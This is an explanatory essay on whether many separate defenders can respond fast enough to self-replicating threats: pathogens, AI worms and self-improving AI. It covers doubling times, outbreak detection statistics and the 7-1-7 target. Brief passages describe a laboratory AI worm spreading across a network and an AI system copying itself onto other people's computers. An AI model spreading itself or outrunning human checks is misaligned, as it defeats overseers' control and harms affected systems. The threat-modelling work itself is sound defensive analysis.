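# Can many separate defenders respond fast enough to pathogens, AI worms and self-improving AI?

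## The question and the terms it needs

Some threats grow by making more of themselves. An infectious disease spreads from person to person, and a computer worm, which is malicious software, copies itself from machine to machine without human help. An AI system able to do AI research could help to build a more capable successor, which could then do the same. The harm from such threats depends heavily on how late the response comes, and the speeds involved differ enormously. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds as it began to spread. No vaccine against a new disease has ever been ready within 100 days, the current target of governments and manufacturers, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year.

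Most of the world's defences against pathogens, AI worms and self-improving AI are separate. Each country has its own health agency, and each company looks after its own servers and decides when to disconnect them. The question is whether these separate defenders can detect a threat, decide what to do and do it before the threat causes unacceptable harm, or whether responding that fast requires a single guardian with the power to act everywhere. The time available depends on how much harm is acceptable. A defender who can tolerate ten thousand infections has more time than one who can tolerate only ten.

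### Delay, growth and defence

Response latency is the time from the start of a threat to an effective response. It is the sum of three delays. Detection delay runs from the start of the threat until some defender recognises it. In an outbreak, this is the time from the first infection until a doctor or laboratory realises that something new is spreading. Decision delay runs from that recognition until someone with authority orders a response. Deployment delay runs from the order until enough people or machines are protected to stop the spread. Shortening one delay can do little good if another remains long. For example, a laboratory may identify a virus in a day, but people may still wait months for protection if the vaccine takes that long to manufacture.

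Two quantities describe how the threat grows. The doubling time is how long the number of infected people or machines takes to double. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. The threat spreads if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. R doesn't measure speed. If each patient infects two others, R is 2 whether that takes a day or a month, but defenders have far less time to respond if it takes a day.

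Hardening means protection put in place before an attack, which blocks or slows it without anyone having to react. A software update that an administrator installed last month is hardening against this month's worm. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines a pandemic in 2042, when most buildings already run air filters. The filters cut transmission heavily before anyone has identified the virus. To push R below 1, only 60% of people then need to wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home when they test positive. The story is fiction, and Buterin gives no calculation for the 60%, but it shows that the more hardening lowers R in advance, the less people have to lower it quickly during an outbreak.

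In decentralized defence, many actors each watch, decide and act for themselves. They may share information, but they are independent because each has the power to act on its own. A guardian is a single AI system, or one authority using it, that can detect and stop dangerous activity everywhere. Many real arrangements fall between the two, such as a national agency that can give orders at home but only advice abroad.

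### What grows in each case

For a pathogen, growth means more infected people. The doubling time is usually days, because a virus needs time to multiply inside one person before it can spread to the next. People recover or die, and those who recover often keep some immunity, so an epidemic leaves fewer people to infect as it spreads.

For a worm, growth means more infected machines. Copying software takes almost no time, and distance hardly matters. An infected computer stays infected, and can keep infecting others, until someone cleans or disconnects it. R still applies, as the number of machines that one infected machine infects before then.

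Self-improving AI fits the vocabulary less well. What grows is capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the things a system can do, and there may be no victims at all while it grows. The danger lies in what the system, or whoever controls it, could do once its abilities have outrun everyone else's means of checking it. R has no obvious meaning here, and a doubling time exists only after someone has chosen a measure of capability to double. An effective response also looks different. Nobody can vaccinate against a capability, so defenders would have to halt the improvement, restrict what the system can reach, or improve their own tools at a similar pace. (An AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers would be spreading as well, and for that part of its behaviour the language of worms would serve.)

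### Drexler's shields and Freitas's calculation

The question is older than the AI systems that now make it urgent, and it first arose over machines that nobody has built. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described "assemblers", microscopic devices that would build products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. An assembler that could feed on ordinary living matter and copy itself without limit might consume the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". Molecular technology has since developed quite differently, but the strategic problem Drexler saw remains.

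His answer was the "active shield", an automated defence that would hunt down dangerous replicators wherever they appeared, somewhat like the white blood cells of the immune system. He thought a fixed wall might keep out small replicators but would not hold against organised malice on a large scale. He believed active shields were possible for two reasons. Living things have fought off invading replicators for a billion years, failing often but succeeding enough to show that defence can work. A defender also fights on home ground, with prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge.

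Drexler did not expect rival powers to manage the transition as equals. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and keep a rough military balance, but with swift replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He therefore wanted a "leading force", which in 1986 meant the cooperating democracies, to use its lead to develop the shields before anyone else could build the threat. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead would allow a million years' worth of design work. His proposal doesn't fit neatly into either answer to the question. The finished shield resembles an immune system, in which countless cells react on the spot, but a single coalition with overwhelming power has to build it first. Drexler saw the danger of concentrating power this way and called for checks and balances and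 institutions open to public scrutiny.

*Engines of Creation* lacked a timetable. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, supplied one fourteen years later in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He asked how fast self-replicating nanomachines could eat the biosphere, which he called "ecophagy", and whether anyone could detect and stop them in time.

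He began with the worst case. The simplest machine able to digest living matter would need about 70 million atoms, he estimated, and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If nothing gets in the way, the total mass of machines after a time *t* is

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first machine, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and τ is the copying time of 100 seconds. Growth stops when the carbon in living things runs out, at about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. The mass must therefore grow by a factor of roughly 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is about 76, and 76 times 100 seconds comes to 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. Distance would give little protection. From a single release point the wind would need about a month to carry the machines round the globe, but an attacker with a million release points could cut that to 40 minutes.

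Waste heat limits how fast the machines can multiply. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of new machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, a figure he took from Drexler's later technical work. This hardly matters when the machines are few, but when they are many they warm the planet, and if they work too fast they burn or boil the organic matter they feed on. In one of his examples, the machines reach the heat limit when they amount to only 0.001% of the mass of all living things, and the last 17 or so doublings then take about seven months. Machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter and be detected sooner, while slower ones could warm the Earth too little for those measurements to detect but would need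 many years, during which defenders could find them by direct sampling and plants might partly grow back.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Freitas also did the calculation for machines a thousand times more efficient, which Drexler had thought possible in theory. Their final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them. Freitas set that case aside because no known design came close to that efficiency.

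Freitas's calculation for "gray dust" leaves little time to respond. Gray dust would consist of airborne machines that use sunlight and carbon dioxide from the air to copy themselves about every 2,750 seconds until they block out the sun. Instruments of the time could detect a 1% dimming of sunlight. Starting from one machine, the dust would reach that level after 1.85 days and darken the sky completely after 2.0 days, about three and a half hours later. Freitas proposed launching defensive robots that do not copy themselves, in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, about one per town, to drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere. One sweep would take about 24 hours.

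On those figures, the defenders would miss the deadline by most of a day. Freitas argued that they would still win, because machines that run on sunlight begin to shade one another once they have darkened the sky. Their growth then stops being exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon. He also sketched a much denser net that could filter the air in about 15 minutes. He suggested that sufficiently discriminating dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of the full amount. That is a million times more sensitive than relying on the 1% dimming, but by his formula it would add only about ten and a half hours of warning.

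Freitas concluded that all the scenarios he examined "appear to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring". He recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from satellites, a long-term research programme on countermeasures, and an immediate international moratorium on building free-foraging artificial replicators in hardware. He was optimistic largely because defenders can manufacture and position their machines in advance, so that the only delay after an alarm is the time needed to launch them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) restated the finding, saying that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

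In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet discussion list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been general, then raised several concerns. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a follow-up in the same discussion, made the more damaging argument that even if every detail of Freitas's paper were right, it would not establish a safe path to the technology. Nations would use the technology for fighter aircraft and mass-produced nuclear weapons long before anyone released a replicator. The follow-up also argued that the battles in the paper were too simple to represent a real arms race, in which each side adapts to the other.

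Freitas's timetable has another gap. He worked out when sensors would notice the machines and how long the clean-up would take, but he gave no figure for the time someone would need to decide that the alarm was real and order the launch. A critic of active shields raised this problem on the website Nanotechnology Now in 2004. The critic argued that a launch against runaway replicators must be immediate to work, and that stopping to check the alarm could be disastrous because "to delay is to die". But a launch in error could kill millions. Letting a computer decide would save time but add the risk of computer error or malicious intent. The same dilemma arises outside nanotechnology wherever a false alarm is damaging and the threat doubles faster than people can meet to decide on a response.

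### Why speed might decide the matter

One main argument for a guardian is that it could respond faster. Many separate defenders each have to notice a threat, persuade one another that it is real and then act one by one, while the threat keeps doubling. A single authority could skip the persuasion. This argument loses most of its force if separate defenders are fast enough anyway, but if they are far too slow, even people who dislike the idea of a guardian will find it harder to refuse one. Buterin, who does dislike it, accepts this link. He writes that decentralized and democratic societies thrive when defence is easy, and when it is hard he expects a period of general conflict that ends in rule by the strongest. His programme, "d/acc" (short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), therefore focuses on technologies that favour the defender.

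The speed of separate defenders could not alone settle whether a central guardian is needed. An attack that does all its damage at once leaves no time to respond, so the case for a guardian to prevent such attacks would stand even if separate defenders were very fast. Buterin's main objection to central control, that the centre is often itself the source of the risk, would also stand, because a fast response does not help much against a guardian that has gone wrong.

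A guardian would also have a response latency. It might recognise an outbreak sooner if it could see every hospital's records, and it could give an order without waiting for anyone's agreement, but it would still have to wait for the factory to fill the vials. Centralising the defence removes only the delay caused by having separate defenders, and that delay's share of the total will differ between a virus and a worm. If a threat doubles in seconds and any human decision takes an hour, a single authority run by people will respond as late as a thousand separate ones. The remaining options are hardening potential targets or permitting machines to act before a person has looked at the threat.

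## How growth rate and delay decide the outcome

### The latency budget

Suppose a threat begins with N₀ infections and doubles every T₂ days while nobody responds. After t days the number of infections is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T₂)

Defenders who want to keep that number below a limit H need an effective response before N(t) reaches H. Solving for t gives the latency budget, the longest response latency L that keeps harm below the limit:

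L ≤ T₂ × log₂(H/N₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between N₀ and H. Growth by a factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At Slammer's 8.5 seconds per doubling, defenders have about 85 seconds. Against a virus that doubles every 3 days, roughly the pace of early Covid-19, they have 30 days. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran an experimental AI worm on an isolated network. It doubled roughly every 1.6 days on average, which would give defenders 16 days.

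| Threat | Doubling time | Budget for tenfold growth | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Laboratory AI worm | 1.6 days | 5 days | 11 days | 16 days |
| Virus like early Covid-19 | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 30 days |

Tolerating more harm gives a defender little extra time. Accepting ten times as many infections adds only 3.3 doublings, which against Slammer is 28 seconds. Halving the doubling time halves the time available to respond, however many infections the defender can accept.

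Detection, decision and deployment all use up the same limited time. With a 3-day doubling time, infections quadruple during a six-day delay, whether a committee spends those days deciding or a laboratory spends them identifying the virus. An attacker can also shorten the time available by releasing the virus in a thousand places at once. This raises N₀ from 1 to 1,000 and, if H stays the same, leaves defenders about ten fewer doublings in which to respond.

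Choosing H is partly a political matter. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes three things governments have meant by an outbreak being "under control". In Ebola outbreaks the aim has usually been to eliminate the virus from an area. British officials dealing with mpox in 2022 and 2023 thought they could not yet eliminate it and aimed only to stop the epidemic growing. Many Covid-19 lockdowns had the more modest aim of keeping severe cases at a level hospitals could handle. Modellers have to pick a number. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* simulates outbreaks that start with 20 cases, and counts an outbreak as controlled if it dies out before reaching 10,000. Growing from 20 cases to 10,000 is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, and takes 27 days if cases double every 3 days.

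The formula assumes every infection keeps finding new victims at the same rate. This assumption fails in several ways, the simplest of which is saturation. As a threat uses up its targets, more of its attempts land on people or machines that are already infected or immune. In the standard model, logistic growth, the growth rate shrinks in proportion to the share of targets left. The threat then reaches half its targets one doubling time later than the simple formula predicts, and 90% about 3.3 doubling times later. Most of the harm has happened by then, so the correction is too small to matter for any limit well below the whole population.

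Limited physical capacity can also slow the spread. Slammer had at least 75,000 machines to infect. If it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, slowing only as it ran out of uninfected machines, it would have infected 90% of them in under three minutes. Moore and colleagues found that its growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the network lacked the bandwidth to carry more of its traffic. It infected more than 90% of the machines within ten minutes.

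Uneven contact makes the early course of an outbreak hard to predict. Thompson and colleagues note that for many pathogens, a small share of infected people causes a large share of new infections. Most introductions of such a disease may die out, while one that takes hold can grow much faster than the average would lead one to expect. If one infected person infects 15 others at a crowded event, the number of people infected has doubled four times in one evening.

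The doubling time can also change. The Alpha variant of the Covid-19 virus spread more easily than earlier variants and set off a surge of cases in Britain. If the doubling time shrinks, as it might with an AI system that speeds up its own improvement, defenders have less time to respond than they would calculate from the current doubling time.

### How much protection is enough

A response stops the spread when it brings R below 1. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the value of R before anyone responds and before anyone is immune. The doubling time depends on R₀ and on the generation time Tg, which is the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give the approximation

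T₂ ≈ ln 2 × Tg / (R₀ − 1)

A disease with a generation time of 6 days and an R₀ of 2.4 doubles about every 3 days. If people halve their contacts, R falls to 1.2. The epidemic still grows because R is above 1, but the doubling time rises to about 21 days, and the time cases take to grow a thousandfold rises from 30 days to about 208. A measure too weak to stop an epidemic can therefore give defenders several more months to prepare one that will.

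The share of people who need protection follows from R₀. If a random share p of the population has complete protection, an infection that would have caused R₀ new ones causes only R₀ × (1 − p). This is below 1 when

p > 1 − 1/R₀

The right-hand side is the coverage threshold. It is 58% for an R₀ of 2.4, 80% for an R₀ of 5 and 90% for an R₀ of 10. (The 60% in Buterin's story about the air-filtered city of 2042 is what this formula gives if the filters have already brought R down to 2.5 and the remaining measures work perfectly.)

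Protection is usually incomplete, which raises the share of people who need it. If a vaccine blocks 70% of transmission, the required share is the threshold divided by 0.7. For an R₀ of 2.4, that is 83% of the population. For an R₀ of 5, it is 114%, so vaccinating everyone would not be enough. Uneven contact can raise or lower the threshold. Protecting the people with the most contacts first lowers it, although health officials often struggle to identify them in advance. If unprotected people live close together and mostly meet one another, the disease can keep spreading among them after the country has passed the threshold.

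Because of the threshold, the day a response begins is a poor guide to when it will work. Suppose a vaccination campaign covers the population at a steady pace and takes 30 days to reach the threshold. Under the approximation above, the growth rate falls in a straight line from its full value to zero over those 30 days, so the epidemic grows as much as it would have in 15 days with no campaign. If infections double every 3 days, that is five doublings, or 32 times as many infections. The campaign would have to start by day 15 to keep total growth within a thousandfold. The simple formula is therefore somewhat too strict, because it counts all 30 days of the campaign against the budget.

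Infections continue after R falls below 1. Each new infection leads to an average of R/(1 − R) more over all later generations, which is one more at an R of 0.5 and nine more at 0.9. If a response only just brings R below 1, cases can therefore still multiply several times over, so defenders who must keep the total under a firm limit need either to act earlier or to push R well below 1.

### Spread before symptoms

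Before a vaccine exists, health agencies have to rely on finding infected people and keeping them away from others. To find out which diseases this could stop, Fraser and colleagues modelled the isolation of people with symptoms, and then the tracing and quarantine of everyone those people had infected. The outcome depended mainly on R₀ and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never have any.

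If health workers isolate people as soon as symptoms appear, and isolation prevents a fraction ε of the infections those people would go on to cause, the reproduction number becomes

R = R₀ × [1 − ε(1 − θ)]

With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and R equals R₀ × θ, the number of people a patient infects before falling ill. Isolation alone can then stop the outbreak only if θ is below 1/R₀. Otherwise, hiring more staff to isolate patients sooner after their symptoms begin cannot stop it, because patients have already infected enough people to sustain the outbreak.

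SARS, which caused about 800 deaths in 2003, was well inside the limit. Fraser and colleagues' fit to the Hong Kong outbreak put R₀ at 2 to 4, and they estimated θ at below 11%. Patients were most infectious five to ten days after falling ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them. Even with an R₀ of 4, a patient infected at most 0.44 others on average before symptoms. At those upper estimates, isolation that prevents 90% of later infections lowers R to 0.8, but isolation that prevents only 75% leaves R at 1.3, and the outbreak grows.

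Smallpox has an estimated R₀ of 4 to 10, with up to 20% of transmission happening before symptoms. Isolating patients when symptoms appear would be enough over much of that range, but not at the upper end, where a patient would infect two people before the rash appeared. For influenza, an estimated 30% to 50% of transmission happens before symptoms, so even perfect isolation would fail against strains with an R₀ above 3.3 at the low estimate, or above 2 at the high one.

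Covid-19 resembled influenza in this respect. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) estimated that one third to one half of transmission came before symptoms, based on 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other. The bidirectional tracing study used a central value of 48%. At that value and an R₀ of 2.4, immediate and perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would still leave R at 1.15.

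Tracing can get past the limit because it finds people before they fall ill, but only if tracers reach them before they infect others. Thompson and colleagues point out that when the generation time is short, contacts may already have done so by the time a tracer calls. Ferretti and colleagues therefore looked at phone apps that could notify contacts faster. The 2004 model is optimistic about tracing, which it assumes is immediate and complete. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a review of early Covid-19 research, describes a less optimistic model in which tracing and isolation succeeded at an R₀ above 2.5 when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms.

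Delay in isolating patients makes a disease harder to control in the same way as early infectiousness does. If a patient waits three days after symptoms begin before going to hospital, isolation can't prevent any transmission in those days, and Fraser and colleagues count it as part of θ. If a disease has an R₀ of 3 and a θ of 10%, isolation at the first symptom brings R down to 0.3. If delays raise the share of transmission that escapes isolation to 40%, R is 1.2 and isolation no longer controls the disease. During the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, these delays shortened as public announcements urged people to report early.

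An estimate of θ can also go out of date. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* shows that the share of transmission from people with few symptoms changed during the pandemic. When hospitals isolate sick people sooner, those people infect fewer others, so a larger share of transmission comes from people without symptoms. A high θ measured mid-outbreak may therefore mean that isolation is working. To judge whether isolation can succeed, officials need θ and the reproduction number measured at the same time.

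These measures can work even when some spread is hidden. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulated bird flu among people, with 40% of infections causing no symptoms and an R₀ of only 1.1. Tracing 40% of contacts, with those who had symptoms isolating themselves, cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10 and the largest from 5,705 to under 1,000. Even patchy measures are enough when R₀ is that close to 1, but if it is high and much of the spread is silent, defenders need measures that don't depend on symptoms, such as mass testing, vaccines or cleaner air.

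### The first alarm and the last responder

The calculations so far treat the defence as a single actor with a single delay. With many separate defenders, the delays vary. This helps detection, because one defender who notices the threat early can raise the alarm. But it hurts deployment, because stopping the spread requires enough defenders to reach the coverage threshold, including some of the slow ones.

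Imagine 100 independent defenders, each of whom takes 10 days on average to do some task. Suppose the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which a defender who has not yet finished is always equally likely to finish in the next hour, however long the wait so far. Many then finish early and a few take very long. With 100 defenders at work, the first finishes after 10/100 of a day on average, which is 0.1 day or about two and a half hours. The next takes another 10/99 of a day, and so on, with the gaps widening as fewer defenders remain. The 90th finishes after about 23 days. The last takes, on average,

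10 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 52 days

The group as a whole notices the threat 100 times faster than its average member does. But when the task is installing a patch or vaccinating a district, the group needs 23 days to reach 90% coverage and more than seven weeks to finish.

How much the slow defenders matter depends on the threat. If delays are exponentially distributed with an average of m, coverage reaches the threshold after m × ln R₀. That is about 9 days for the disease with an R₀ of 2.4 and 23 days for an R₀ of 10. For the disease, the slowest two fifths of defenders do not affect whether the epidemic stops. The 52-day figure applies when a single unprotected defender is enough for disaster, for example if a dangerous AI system needs only one company willing to run it.

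The figure of 0.1 day holds only if the defenders are independent. If the 100 defenders buy their monitoring from the same five suppliers, and everyone using a supplier's product sees the threat at the same moment, they are in effect five detectors and the first alarm comes after 2 days. Shared blind spots are worse. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a threat is hidden from every defender for 60 days. The average time to the first alarm is then about 6 days, nearly all of it due to that one in ten chance, and raising the number of defenders from 100 to 1,000 would shorten it by about two hours.

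The exponential distribution also overstates how fast the quickest defenders can be, because it allows delays close to zero. In practice, some steps take a minimum time for everyone. Fraser and colleagues put the average time from SARS infection to symptoms at 4.25 days. If nobody can notice a disease in its first four days, and each defender then needs another six on average, the first of 100 alarms comes after 4.06 days on average. Having many defenders removes almost all of the six-day delay but can't bring the first alarm below the four-day minimum.

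An early alarm is useful only if the other defenders hear it. Suppose each of the 100 defenders needs 10 days on average to notice the threat and another 10 to install protection. If the first to notice tells everyone, and everyone believes it, 90% are protected after about 23 days. If each waits to see the threat for itself, reaching 90% takes about 39 days. Keeping quiet doesn't slow a defender's own response, but it delays the group by 16 days, more than half the 30 days in which a threat that doubles every 3 days grows a thousandfold.

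### Fast detection and false alarms

You can always make a detector faster by letting it raise the alarm on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since factories began to monitor the quality of their products in the 1920s, and they call the problem quickest change detection. Observations arrive one after another, the process that produces them changes at some unknown moment, and an observer has to notice the change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms.

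The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. For each new observation, the detector computes a score, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable that observation is if the change has happened than if it has not. It adds the score to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. The scores are negative on average until the change happens, which keeps the total low, and then become positive on average, so the total climbs. Weak evidence from many observations can therefore add up, whereas the older method of reacting only to a single extreme observation can take a very long time to detect a small change.

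Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how fast any such detector can be. If γ (gamma) is the average number of observations between false alarms and I is the average information that one observation provides after the change, then, when false alarms are rare,

detection delay ≈ ln γ / I

I is the average score after the change, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in language model output, explains the formula in terms of evidence. Keeping false alarms as rare as one in γ observations requires ln γ units of evidence before an alarm, and each observation supplies I units. Lorden showed that no method can beat this delay in the worst case and that CUSUM achieves it as false alarms become rarer. Fifteen years later, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any false-alarm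 rate (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, *Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

The numbers for a worked example come from Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*. Let the observations be a hospital's daily count of patients with fever, scaled so that its normal day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 1. An outbreak raises the average by 0.5. The information per observation is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. If the hospital accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days, the delay is

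ln 1,000 / 0.125 = 6.9 / 0.125 ≈ 55 days

At a 3-day doubling, 55 days is about 18 doublings, far beyond the budget. A real outbreak would be detected sooner, since the number of fever patients grows with it, but the signal is weakest at the start, when time matters most. Accepting a false alarm every 100 days shortens the delay only to 37 days, because the delay varies with the logarithm of the false-alarm rate. A better test that doubles the shift from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the information and shortens the delay to 14 days with no extra false alarms. Investing in better sensors therefore achieves more than accepting more false alarms.

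Lorden's criterion treats each day of delay as equally harmful, which is wrong for a threat that multiplies. Halme and Koivunen describe a version by H. Vincent Poor in which the penalty for delay grows by a fixed factor with each observation. The best detector is then CUSUM with the logarithm of that factor added to the total at every step. For harm that doubles every three observations, the added amount is 0.23. In the hospital example, the total drifts down by 0.125 a day when there is no outbreak. With the addition it would drift up and eventually raise the alarm even without an outbreak, so a signal that weak is of little use against a threat that grows that fast.

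Defenders who pool their observations can detect a change sooner because their information adds up. If ten hospitals see the same shift and their random variation is independent, the information per day is 1.25 and the delay falls from 55 days to about 5.5. If the outbreak has reached only one of the ten, the other nine add only noise. Halme and Koivunen compared six detection methods on 100 simulated data streams, with the change affecting 1, 25, 50 or all 100 of them. Methods designed for a change in a few streams were the fastest when only one had changed, but lost that advantage as more were affected. When it is not known in advance how strongly each stream will change, the minimum delay includes an extra term that grows with the number of streams and can exceed the basic delay. This matters for new diseases, whose pattern nobody knows beforehand.

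Companies and governments are often unwilling to share raw data, but may be willing to share an alarm. In *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor (2008) analysed sensors that each run their own CUSUM and send one message, an alarm, to a centre that acts on the first alarm it receives. As false alarms become rarer, this scheme does as well as a centre that sees all the data. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) extends the result to cases where the change may reach the sensors at different times and the aim is to detect its first arrival.

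Other work seems to contradict this, largely because it makes different assumptions about the threat. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) calls the first-alarm rule suboptimal. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) finds that the centre can match the performance of full data sharing by waiting until all the sensors signal a change at the same time. If a threat starts in one place, the sensor there has all the evidence, so waiting for the others gains nothing. But if it appears everywhere at once, each sensor has only part of the evidence, and acting on one alarm ignores the rest. The survey also reports that in simulations, rules based on local decisions matched full data sharing only when false alarms were unreasonably rare.

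A group that acts on the first alarm from any defender will also act on false alarms. If each of 100 defenders has one false alarm in 1,000 days, the group has one every 10 days, and people will soon start ignoring the alarms. For the group to have only one in 1,000 days, each defender would have to cut its rate to one in 100,000 days, and by Lorden's formula its detection delay would rise by two thirds.

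Requiring confirmation can reduce false responses with little added delay. Suppose the group responds only when three defenders raise the alarm within a day of one another. If false alarms are independent, three will coincide about once in six years. When a real threat is visible to all 100 defenders and their delays average 10 days, the third alarm arrives after 0.3 days, about five hours after the first. But a faulty update from a common supplier could set off dozens of false alarms together. And if a virus starts in one city, the other 99 have nothing to detect at first, so the group can't respond until the virus has reached at least two more.

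## Detecting an outbreak and deciding to act

When a new virus appears in one city, the rest of the world can't respond until someone there notices it. Word has to pass from patients to nurses, laboratory staff and then officials, and any of them can delay it by days or weeks.

### From the first patient to the first order

A newly infected person has no symptoms at first. For Bundibugyo virus, the member of the Ebola family that caused a large epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, this period lasts 2 to 21 days, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026). The early symptoms are fever, tiredness and headache, which are easy to mistake for malaria. In the first nine months of the West African Ebola epidemic, patients reached hospital an average of about five days after falling ill. A nurse or doctor then has to suspect something unusual, which can take from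 an hour to several months.

A laboratory can test for a known virus within hours of receiving a good sample, but getting the sample there can take days. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reports that two samples collected in Ituri province on 3 and 7 May 2026 did not reach the national laboratory in Kinshasa until 14 May. The samples were small and had not been kept cold. Official reporting can be quicker, since the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, give a government 48 hours to assess a possible emergency and another 24 hours to notify WHO. Someone with authority over hospitals, schools or borders then has to decide which measures to order.

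Detection delay and decision delay are hard to separate in practice, because a village nurse may be sure of an outbreak weeks before a ministry is. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) measured the time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery, using WHO's published reports. The median fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009, but a disease that doubles every 3 days still grows 25-fold in 14 days.

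### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and his colleagues proposed a standard for how quickly outbreaks should be detected and acted on. It allows 7 days to detect each suspected outbreak after it emerges, 1 more day to tell the responsible health authority, and another 7 days to complete seven early actions. In that final period, the authorities should send investigators, assess who is at risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treatment and infection control in clinics, start protective measures in the community, inform the public and set up a body to coordinate the work. The three periods total 15 days, in which a disease that doubles every 3 days grows 32-fold.

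In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) tested the target on 41 events that occurred between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials in each country chose serious events that represented the risks the country faced, reconstructed the dates from records, and met for a day to check the dates and agree on what had caused the delays.

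| Stage | Target | Median | Longest | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 24 days | 71% |
| All early actions | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |
| All three stages | 15 days | – | – | 27% |

Officials took the first action within a day of notification in 80% of events, but they finished all seven early actions within a week in only about half. Performance also varied with the disease. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Lassa fever, met the full target, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. In those ten outbreaks, the median time to complete the early actions was 31 days.

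The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease, which accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles that officials listed. The most common obstacle to notification was that whoever noticed the event didn't tell the right authority, and the most common obstacle to response was a lack of money and supplies. Most obstacles to detection arose in clinics and communities, while the factors that sped up a response came most often from national government. Bochner and colleagues cite a fund for early outbreak investigations in Nigeria that cut the median time to respond from 6 days to 2. Separate clinics may therefore have to notice outbreaks, but a central authority that can release money quickly helps them act on what they find.

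The evaluation used a small sample, and officials both chose the events and graded their own performance. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a later and far larger study, covers all 1,435 events that met Thailand's criteria for a health threat between January 2024 and June 2025. Thai officials met the target for detection in 85% of events, for notification in 73% and for response in 83%, but met all three in only 50%. Even a system that does well at each stage can often miss at least one target. The two studies selected events differently, so the gap between 27% and 50% doesn't show that responses have improved worldwide.

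The 7-1-7 clock can also start late. For a disease that is not normally present, it starts when the first patient whom investigators can link to the outbreak develops symptoms. If nobody finds the earlier patients, the time they spent infecting others does not count.

### Four epidemics and their dates

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in Guangdong province, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. Doctors there recognised an unusual contagious pneumonia in January, but the province did not report the epidemic publicly until 11 February 2003, when it announced 305 cases. Ten days later a sick doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. By 5 July every known chain of infection had ended. The outbreak could still be contained after a delay of nearly four months partly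 because people with SARS rarely spread it before they had symptoms.

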